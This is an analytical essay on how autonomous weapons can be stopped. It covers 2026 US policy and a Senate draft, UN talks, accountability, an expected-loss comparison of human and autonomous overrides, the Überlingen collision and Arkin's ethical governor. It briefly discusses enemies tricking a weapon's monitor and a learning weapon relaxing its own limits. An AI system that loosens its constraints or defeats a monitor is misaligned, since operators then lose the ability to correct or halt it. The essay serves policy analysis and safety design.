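During 2026 the administration pushed to field these weapons faster. On 9 January, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth ordered a policy requiring companies to accept any lawful use of the AI models they sell to the Pentagon. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, read the order as a sign that the department would reassess its earlier restraints. The AI company Anthropic then refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon took coercive measures against the company. Such contract terms can keep a particular piece of software out of a weapon but cannot stop the weapon once it is in flight.

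The targeting doctrine approved in April covers AI that acts under human monitoring, but NDTV reports that it also says the speed of future warfare and rivals' progress in AI may require completely autonomous systems. If nobody could correct such a system in time, its overrides would have to be autonomous. The doctrine also calls for clear ethical guidelines on decisions involving AI but does not supply them.

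A Pentagon official responded that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This is hard to reconcile with Phalanx, which does both in automatic mode, unless the official meant only newer software.

President Trump's memorandum of 5 June gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to rewrite Directive 3000.09. A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth to ask how the rewrite would prevent friendly fire and civilian deaths (Senator Gallego's office, 2026). He praised the existing directive for ensuring that weapons "allow for termination", but none of his six questions was about whether the new version would keep that requirement.

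His letter also warned that if an American weapon based abroad killed an ally's soldiers or civilians, the host country might close its bases or airspace to American forces. An enemy could therefore gain more from tricking a hastily fielded weapon into one mistaken attack than from shooting it down. Such an enemy would try to cause a missed stop, whereas one who jams a drone is usually content with a false stop. A monitor that ends the mission whenever its data look suspicious would make missed stops harder to cause and false stops easier.

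The Pentagon does not seem to have published a rewritten directive by early December, three months after the deadline, so the 2023 edition is still the latest public version. The Pentagon may have finished a rewrite without releasing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine.

The Pentagon is reorganising the forces that would use these weapons. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that Hegseth announced a new command on 30 September to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. The memo, dated 30 November, calls for the command to begin operating by October 2027. A single command could give every service's drones the same well-tested override, but it could also spread a flawed monitor to all of them.

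### The Senate's proposed requirements

Congress may turn some of these policies into law. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the defence act for fiscal year 2027. According to Liang, the draft would require autonomous weapons to have:

- supervision by human operators, with enough monitoring data for them to do it
- methods for intervention or termination
- "fail-safe mechanisms to enable manual control"
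- records of the data and logic used to select targets

These requirements favour human-operated overrides more strongly than the directive does. A munition that nobody can recall after launch would have difficulty meeting them, unless a timer counts as a method of termination. The third requirement is the oddest to an engineer, because it treats manual control as the safe condition. That may be true of a gun with a trained crew beside it, but a loitering munition that has lost its link has nobody to take control. Even a trained crew can mishandle a sudden handover, as on Air France Flight 447.

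The draft would also write the directive's review process into law and create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. If crews reported near misses honestly, the repository could be used to count the mistakes that human supervisors caught in time, which accident reports leave out.

The Pentagon's office for operational testing would be responsible for testing, but Liang notes that the department's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. The House Armed Services Committee's version, approved on 5 June, is less demanding than the Senate's. It would direct the Pentagon to update the directive and consider many of the same issues, but leaves more of the detail to the department. Liang thought it uncertain whether the Senate text would pass Congress, and its requirements would become law only if the final act included them.

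### The United Nations talks

Governments have discussed lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has a protocol requiring some mines to destroy or deactivate themselves. A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) drafted possible rules for LAWS between 2024 and 2026. Its *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025) includes a measure under which governments should ensure that these weapons can be "deactivated in a timely manner and/or" carry a device that destroys, deactivates or neutralises them.

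The words "and/or" allow a government to install an abort link, a timer or both. A munition with no receiver would comply if its battery ran down after a few hours, even though nobody could call off an attack before then. The draft also sets no failure rate and does not define "timely", unlike the mine protocol, which sets time limits in days and the maximum share of mines that may stay live.

Other measures in the draft would reduce reliance on overrides. They limit the types of target, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of engagements a weapon may carry out by itself. The limit on engagements directly restricts potential damage. If a munition needs new permission after two attacks, an unnoticed fault can cause at most two wrong attacks. Another measure would prevent a weapon from significantly changing its mission parameters without human intervention, including through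 learning during the operation. This would stop the weapon from relaxing its own limits, but would not prevent faulty behavior learned in training.

The final report may not contain the December wording. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists a newer version from June 2026 and two drafts of the final report, the second circulated the day before the group adopted its report on 4 September. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a meeting the following week, Austria complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute and that the group had deleted important paragraphs. Robert in den Bosch, the group's Dutch chair, said the agreed elements included human judgement and control, measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life, and accountability, but he did not mention deactivation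 or self-destruction.

Some governments want common rules to specify little. At the same meeting, Russia accepted that human control is important but wanted each state to choose its forms and methods. It saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and claimed that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war. In another United Nations transcript, Türkiye opposed any step towards a binding treaty. It also stated for the record that the text's references to control and human judgement do not require constant direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. Under that interpretation, a government could rely on an autonomous override for the phases when nobody is in contact with the weapon.

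The full conference met in November to decide what to do with the group's work. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed negotiations on binding rules. But the convention works by consensus, so a single country can block a decision. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which draws on Reuters, reports that around 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, while the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed. According to WAMC's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), the conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to work out a possible accord by 2028, but no commitment to make it binding.

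The International Committee of the Red Cross wants more than the December draft. It has called for binding rules and argues that people must keep control over decisions to use force. A weapon that chose its own target and had a reliable self-destruct timer could meet the draft's measure on overrides but might not satisfy the Red Cross, because a timer gives no one control over which target the weapon attacks.

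### Who answers for a mistaken override

The 2023 directive requires anyone who authorises, directs or operates an autonomous weapon to act with appropriate care and follow the law of war. Pentagon staff also remain responsible for how they develop, deploy and use AI. The directive does not specify how to divide responsibility among these people when an override fails, and Human Rights Watch judged the directive an inadequate response to concerns about accountability.

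If an override is human-operated, investigators can usually identify who used it or should have used it. The *Gettysburg* inquiry could fault particular people because it found that those on watch had enough time and information to prevent the shooting. But if an operator has only three seconds and sees only the weapon's own video, blaming them for failing to stop the weapon would punish someone who had little chance of doing so, and might spare the officials who designed the job.

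The prospect of blame also affects how people use the override. If a navy punishes sailors for halting a correct engagement but excuses those who trusted the machine, its sailors will learn to let the machine fire. The law may create the opposite incentive, because an operator who recognises that a target is civilian, has a working abort and does nothing may violate the duty to cancel the attack. Wrongly stopping an attack mostly harms the operator's own side, so it is usually a matter for military discipline.

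Nobody makes a decision at the moment an autonomous override acts, so responsibility shifts to people who made choices earlier. Suppose a munition reaches the edge of its permitted area, destroys itself as designed and drops wreckage on a village. A commander drew the boundary, engineers chose self-destruction over a flight to an empty field, and senior officials approved the design, so each of them can blame the others.

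Responsibility can be unclear even when no device has failed. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a formation of tanks spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. It is unclear whether the drones may hunt for individual tanks, and whether the commander who approved the original target is responsible if doing so violates the law of war.

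An override could resolve part of this uncertainty by halting the attack when the formation breaks up and prompting a person for new instructions. Anyone who then told the swarm to continue would be making a new decision, and an inquiry could examine what that person knew. But if that person saw only information from the drones, the approval might record who approved the attack without adding much judgement. If the link was down, nobody could approve continuing, and a swarm that followed the 2023 directive would have to end the engagement if it could no longer stay within the commander's intended limits.

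Investigators also need evidence of what the override did. The directive requires technology that the relevant personnel can audit, and the Senate committee's draft would add a requirement for records of how a weapon selected its targets. To judge a mistaken override, investigators would also need to know which sensor reading triggered it, when any operator command arrived, and what the operator's screen showed at the time. A single-use munition destroys its memory when it explodes, so it would have to transmit this information beforehand, which it cannot do if an enemy is jamming its link.

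## Which override is better under which conditions, and which should prevail when they disagree?

A human-operated override is better when recognising the fault takes judgement and the operator has a working link to the weapon and time to act. An autonomous override is better when a sensor can measure the fault and a person could not respond in time or has no link to the weapon. Many weapons need both, so designers must decide beforehand which command takes priority when they conflict. For most weapons, a stop command from either source should take effect at once, and resuming an attack should be harder than stopping it. The main exception is a gun defending a ship under attack, because the crew could be killed if it stops firing.

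### Six conditions

| Condition | Favours a human-operated override | Favours an autonomous override |
|---|---|---|
| Time available | Tens of seconds or more | A few seconds or less |
| Link quality | The operator is beside the weapon or has a reliable link | The link is weak, jammed or absent |
| Type of fault | It needs context, such as a radar on a school roof | A sensor can measure it, such as a position outside the permitted area |
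| Cost of a false stop | High, provided a person has time to check the alarm | Low, as when a munition loses one pass over its target |
| Exposure to attack | An enemy can deceive the weapon's sensors | An enemy can jam the link or send false commands over it |
| Weapons per operator | One or a few | Dozens |

A human-operated override fails if there is too little time or no working link, however good the operator's judgement is, and an autonomous override fails if no sensor can detect the fault. The other three conditions matter only when both kinds of override could work.

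For some weapons, such as a missile that picks its own target a few seconds before impact, neither override offers much protection. The safety of these weapons depends on the decision to launch and on the limits set before launch.

*Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) distinguishes direct control, such as an operator's ability to override a machine, from indirect control, which is the trust people can place in how the machine performs. An autonomous override relies on indirect control. Nobody can correct its errors as it acts, so engineers have to find them in testing.

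*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) proposes a numerical score for human control of cyber weapons. A weapon gets 0 for override if it has no abort path, 0.5 if the abort depends on a channel that may be unavailable, and 1 if a designated operator can always abort. Nayak and colleagues score the time to intervene separately, then add both scores to a weighted total. Adding them would be misleading for a physical weapon, because a perfect abort channel is useless if the operator has no time to use it. Nayak and colleagues call their weights illustrative and require a check of each score as well as the total.

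### The expected loss of each arrangement

A simple formula shows how the cost of a false stop affects the choice. Let *p* be the probability that the weapon malfunctions in an engagement, *m* the share of malfunctions the override misses, and *H* the harm from a missed stop. Let *f* be the share of normal engagements the override wrongly halts, and *C* the cost of each false stop. Then:

expected loss = *p* × *m* × *H* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *C*

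The values below are invented. One engagement in 100 involves a malfunction, a missed stop does 100 units of harm, and a false stop costs 1 unit. The operator misses 30 percent of malfunctions and wrongly halts 2 percent of normal engagements. The onboard monitor misses 10 percent and wrongly halts 5 percent. For the operator alone:

0.01 × 0.3 × 100 + 0.99 × 0.02 × 1 ≈ 0.32

The table assumes that the operator and the monitor err independently. If either may stop the weapon, a malfunction gets through only when both miss it, which happens in 3 percent of malfunctions (0.3 × 0.1). If both must agree to stop the weapon, a malfunction gets through when either one misses it.

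| Arrangement | Missed stops | False stops | Loss if a false stop costs 1 | Loss if a false stop costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No override | 100% | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Human alone | 30% | 2% | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Machine alone | 10% | 5% | 0.15 | 1.09 |
| Either may stop | 3% | 6.9% | 0.10 | 1.40 |
| Both must agree | 37% | 0.1% | 0.37 | 0.39 |

When false stops do little harm, letting either the human operator or the autonomous override stop the weapon results in the smallest loss. When the loss from a false stop is set at 20, as it might be for a ship under missile attack, that arrangement results in the largest loss, worse even than having no override. Requiring both to agree before the weapon stops is then best.

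The ranking reverses because normal engagements outnumber malfunctions by 99 to 1. Letting either the human or the machine stop the weapon produces about seven false stops in every hundred normal engagements, and at 20 units of harm each, these outweigh all the harm from malfunctions. With the other values unchanged, letting either stop the weapon is best if a false stop does less than about 3.7 units of harm. The machine alone is best between about 3.7 and 5.6 units, and requiring both to agree is best above that. The human alone is never best with these values, but could be if the operator were more accurate.

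The result also depends on how often the weapon malfunctions. If heavy jamming raised the malfunction rate to one engagement in ten, letting either party stop the weapon would lose about 1.5 units on average, even if each false stop lost 20 units, compared with 3.7 if both had to agree. To choose between these arrangements, a navy therefore needs to estimate both the loss from a false stop and the malfunction rate in combat, which is hard to estimate in peacetime.

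### When the operator and the monitor make the same mistakes

Assuming independent errors is optimistic if the operator watches the weapon's own video, because a decoy or a faulty sensor can mislead both the operator and the monitor. In the extreme case, the operator misses every malfunction that the monitor misses, and the monitor wrongly halts every engagement that the operator wrongly halts. Letting either stop the weapon then gives the same results as the monitor alone, a loss of 0.15 or 1.09. Requiring both to agree gives the same results as the operator alone, a loss of 0.32 or 0.70. The lowest available loss for the ship under attack therefore rises from 0.39 to 0.70.

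The operator and the monitor probably make some of the same errors. Automation bias can increase this overlap if the operator treats the lack of an alarm as proof that nothing is wrong. Suppose this leads the operator to miss 80 percent of the faults that the monitor misses, instead of 30 percent. If false stops do little harm, letting either one stop the weapon would then give a loss of about 0.15, nearly the same as using the monitor alone. Giving the operator a second source of evidence, such as the friendly symbols that the lawyer noticed during the *Gettysburg* shooting, may therefore help more than adding a second operator at the same screen.

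### Opposite commands over Überlingen

On 1 July 2002 a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo jet collided at night near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both aircraft carried TCAS, which tracks nearby aircraft by radio to prevent collisions. If two equipped aircraft are about to collide, their systems coordinate so that one crew gets an instruction to climb and the other to descend.

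FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200* describes the last minute before the collision. An air traffic controller in Zurich told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS instructed them to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. The Boeing's pilots obeyed TCAS, but the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, who repeated his instruction. Their copilot pointed out the TCAS instruction to climb, but the commander answered that the controller was guiding them down. Both aircraft descended and collided 36 seconds after the TCAS instructions.

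The controller was working alone at two radar screens ten feet apart. Maintenance had disabled his visual collision alert and his telephone, so a controller in Karlsruhe who saw the danger couldn't reach him. Twenty-three seconds after the TCAS instruction to descend, the Boeing's crew reported by radio that they were following it, but he did not notice the message, according to the German accident inquiry (BFU, *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02*, 2004).

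Each crew was following its own rules. The Tupolev's flight manual described the controller's instructions as the most important tool and TCAS as an additional one. The Boeing's operator had trained its pilots to obey TCAS even against a controller. The FAA concludes that the aircraft would not have collided if both crews had followed TCAS. The two airlines needed the same rule because TCAS cannot coordinate two aircraft if only one crew obeys it.

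A near-collision in Japan had already shown this danger in January 2001, when a controller confused two flight numbers and told a climbing Boeing 747 to descend. The crew kept descending although their collision-avoidance system, TCAS, instructed them to climb. The other jet was also descending, as its own TCAS had instructed. The pilots could see each other's aircraft and swerved in time, but the manoeuvre seriously injured nine people.

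After the Überlingen collision, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) strengthened its procedures, effective November 2003. The British version, UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, requires pilots to follow the onboard collision-avoidance system even if it conflicts with the controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. According to FlightGlobal, the onboard system is trusted over the controller because the controller's radar updates more slowly and less accurately, especially when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast.

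That reasoning favours the machine only for dangers like a mid-air collision. TCAS measures the distance between aircraft and how fast it is shrinking. ICAO puts its usual warning time at 15 to 35 seconds before the aircraft are closest, which leaves a controller little time to discover a mistake and correct it by radio. By contrast, a munition's sensors may give it no better information than its operator has about whether a building is a school.

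Überlingen also shows why a rule that lets either party stop a weapon is incomplete. The controller and TCAS both gave instructions meant to prevent a collision, but the instructions conflicted, and that created the danger. Similarly, an operator might command a munition to fly home while its monitor commands it to crash in a field. Either command would end the attack, but the munition can carry out only one. Designers therefore need to rank the safe states as well as specify who can stop the weapon. Aviation has such a ranking. In the procedures that ICAO drafted, warnings of a stall, wind shear or approaching ground take precedence over TCAS.

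A written rule didn't end the problem. The journalist David Learmount describes a similar near miss between a Boeing 767 and an Airbus A319. The 767's pilot followed a controller's instruction to climb instead of the onboard system's instruction to descend, and the aircraft passed 400 feet apart vertically. Engineers can build the order of precedence into a weapon so that no crew has to remember it under stress, but this would also remove the discretion that pilots keep to disobey a dangerous instruction.

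The BFU also recommended that aircraft automatically transmit TCAS instructions to controllers. A weapon's operator similarly needs to know when the weapon's monitor overrides its course. An operator who doesn't know that the monitor has turned a munition away may try to correct the turn and undo the override.

### Who may resume the attack

One proposed rule lets either the operator or the monitor stop a weapon, but requires both to agree before it can resume. This protects against a monitor that trips, resets itself and lets the weapon fire again while the fault remains, and against an operator who dismisses a valid alarm out of impatience.

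The rule for resuming matters as much as the rule for stopping. If the operator can lift any stop the monitor imposes, the operator makes every final decision. An operator who misses 30 percent of malfunctions will then let about 30 percent continue, including some the monitor had caught. In that case, the monitor mainly gives the operator more time to think. This can be valuable for a munition that can keep circling, because an operator with 30 seconds may make fewer mistakes than one with three.

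If resuming fire requires both the operator and the monitor to agree, the operator cannot undo the monitor's stops, whether they are right or wrong. A broken sensor could keep a working gun locked while its crew watched a missile approach. An enemy who learned how to trip the monitor could disarm the ship for as long as the deception lasted. This arrangement lost 1.40 in the table, with false stops at 20 units.

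Lifting a false stop quickly reduces that loss. If the crew could lift each one fast enough that it lost 2 units instead of 20, and never lifted a justified stop, letting either party stop the weapon would lose only about 0.17 units. This would be hard, because the crew would have to recognise a false alarm within seconds during an attack. A navy could require both parties' consent in peacetime and let the captain release the gun alone in battle, but it should set that rule before the ship sails.

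Directive 3000.09 is less strict because it does not require the monitor's agreement before an operator lets a halted weapon continue. If the link is jammed, neither rule would allow the attack to resume.

### Overruling the ethical governor

The same problem is most acute with Ronald Arkin's ethical governor, the software that vetoes unlawful attacks. A commander may believe that the governor has wrongly blocked a necessary attack. *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) describes the design and prototype of a "responsibility advisor" to deal with such cases, and examines the consequences of operator overrides.

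Arkin described two kinds of override to Communications of the ACM. The negative override is "like a big red button" that prevents the robot from shooting. The positive override applies when the robot refuses to attack and the operator insists. The system's advisor first explains the refusal, and then two people must approve the use of the weapon. Arkin's design also requires two keys to change the stored constraints that represent the laws of war, so an operator can't bypass a veto by deleting the rule behind it.

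This asymmetry makes sense because a wrongly forbidden attack can often go ahead later, whereas a wrongly permitted one may cause deaths that can't be undone. Requiring two people also has opposite effects on the two commands. If each person recognises 70 percent of bad attacks, and they err independently, letting either press the red button stops 91 percent of bad attacks, while requiring both to press it stops only 49 percent.

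Requiring a second person to give permission is a safeguard. Suppose each of two officers would wrongly overrule a correct veto one time in 20. If they judge independently, both will do so one time in 400, but if the second officer signs whatever the first has signed, the rate stays at one in 20. Firlej and Taeihagh quote a related point from the American delegation to the United Nations talks, that an operator who reflexively approves recommended strikes exercises little, if any, judgement. The second officer therefore needs separate information and the freedom to refuse a superior.

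Getting two signatures takes time, so the rule works only for attacks that can wait. A veto that wrongly stops a gun from firing at an incoming missile also does irreversible harm. For such a gun, two officers could authorise automatic fire in a given direction before the enemy attack begins, and the governor could keep its veto for only a few precisely defined cases.

### Three views of the human's role

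Scharre values people chiefly as a fail-safe, because they can respond to situations that nobody planned for. He describes an American attack in Serbia in April 1999, in which an F-15E crew used a bomb's camera to steer it towards a suspected radar. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture sharpened and showed what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the weapons officer steered the bomb into an empty field. The recording later showed a church and no identifiable radar.

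The abort succeeded because the crew had a live picture, a working link, nine seconds to decide and only one weapon to watch. A monitor that checked only the bomb's height and speed would have found nothing wrong. The case shows that a late human abort is possible, but not how often crews manage one.

Scharre favours combining human and automatic safeguards. His model is the Counter Rocket, Artillery, and Mortar system, which automatically blocks fire into a sector around each friendly aircraft and requires an operator to approve each target, so either safeguard can prevent a shot. The software tracks aircraft more precisely than a person could, and the operator can react to something the software was never built to recognise. He accepts that people add little when time is very short, noting that in computer-assisted chess with 30 to 60 seconds a move, the human adds nothing and may introduce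 mistakes.

Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, reject a single standard for all weapons. In their view, human control has to prevent breaches of the laws of war, keep someone accountable, and ensure that a moral agent makes decisions about life and death. They grade control in five levels:

1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
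2. Software suggests targets and a person chooses among them.
3. Software selects a target and a person must approve the attack.
4. Software selects and attacks while a person supervises and can abort.
5. Software selects and attacks without further human involvement.

Amoroso and Tamburrini would require level 1 or 2 by default and let governments agree on exceptions. Level 3 could suffice for targets that people identified during planning, or where a person confirms that no civilians are present. Level 4 could suffice for systems such as Phalanx that defend occupied ships, vehicles and bases. Amoroso and Tamburrini reject level 5. Weapons that loiter, swarm or rely on learned behaviour need more human control because they are harder to predict.

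Their scheme fits the distinction between faults that need context and faults that don't, since firing on an incoming missile takes less moral judgement than firing on a person in a street. But an operator cannot fully exercise the control described in level 4 over a very fast gun. Phalanx is a defensible exception mainly because of what it shoots at and where. The levels specify who starts an attack but not who may stop one, so a monitor that can only forbid attacks could be added at any level without taking a decision to kill away from a person.

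Arkin trusts machines more because he has a low opinion of how people behave in war. Fear, anger and frustration contribute to atrocities, and a robot has none of them. Its designers could also set a higher threshold for firing than a soldier would use. He acknowledges that the technical problems are daunting and may not be solved, especially getting software to distinguish lawful targets from unlawful ones.

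Human mistakes give his argument some support. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* describes how American F-15 pilots shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994, killing all 26 people on board, after mistaking them for Iraqi aircraft. A controller on a radar plane had cleared the helicopters to enter the area, but that information did not reach the controller on the same plane who was speaking to the fighters. One inquiry counted 130 human errors that contributed. A monitor with the helicopters' flight plan might have blocked the attack, but it would have needed the same information that the second controller lacked.

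All three positions let people abort an attack, and Scharre and Arkin also want software that can block a shot. The positions differ mainly on whether software could ever be trusted to judge a target without a person. Arkin hopes it could, but this depends on software that can recognize targets in real combat, and a prototype advisor cannot demonstrate that. Until someone does, it is safer to use his idea as an additional veto, with a person still choosing the target.

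### A ship's gun, a loitering munition and a mine

In peacetime, wrongly stopping a ship-defence gun does little harm, but a mistaken shot could destroy an airliner. So either the crew or the autonomous monitor should be able to lock the gun, and unlocking it should require both.

Requiring both overrides to agree before the gun stops is only as fast as the operator, so it may reduce losses very little under missile attack, even though the expected-loss table seems to favour it there. If the speed of the attack makes the operator miss 90 percent of malfunctions, the expected loss is about 0.93 units, barely less than the 1.0 without an override.

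A narrower monitor does better. Suppose it stops the gun only under a few unmistakable conditions, such as when the gun points at its own ship or into a sector with a confirmed friendly aircraft. It might miss half of all malfunctions but wrongly halt only 0.2 percent of normal engagements. Acting alone, it would lose about 0.54 units. These figures are also invented, but they suggest a sensible division of work in which the monitor stops the gun under those few conditions and only warns about everything else, while the captain decides when automatic fire begins and can order it to end. If the captain disagrees with a warning, the captain should prevail.

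A loitering munition over a town is the opposite case. Its errors can kill many civilians, recognizing the important errors takes context, and an unnecessary abort usually loses only one attack pass. A person with a current picture of the target should therefore choose it, which matches Amoroso and Tamburrini's default. After that, either the operator or the monitor should be able to call off the dive. An operator's abort should prevail even if the software reports near-total confidence in the target. If the monitor blocks an attack because the target is beside a mapped hospital, two people with separate information should have to approve any exception.

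If the link fails before the dive, the munition should follow its ranked list of safe states instead of attacking. An enemy could then stop attacks by jamming, but over a town that is better than an attack nobody can call off. Over a trench line with no civilians nearby, a commander could reasonably let the munition attack without a link, if tight limits on time and area keep it there.

Usually nobody is watching a mine, so its timer should disarm it by default. Troops who still control the minefield should be able to disarm it sooner, but a radio command should not be able to extend its life indefinitely, because a forged or mistaken command could then leave live mines in a field long after the fighting ends. A commander who wants to hold the position beyond the original limit would have to lay new mines. This is slower and more expensive than resetting a timer, but it forces someone to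 decide again whether the danger is still justified.
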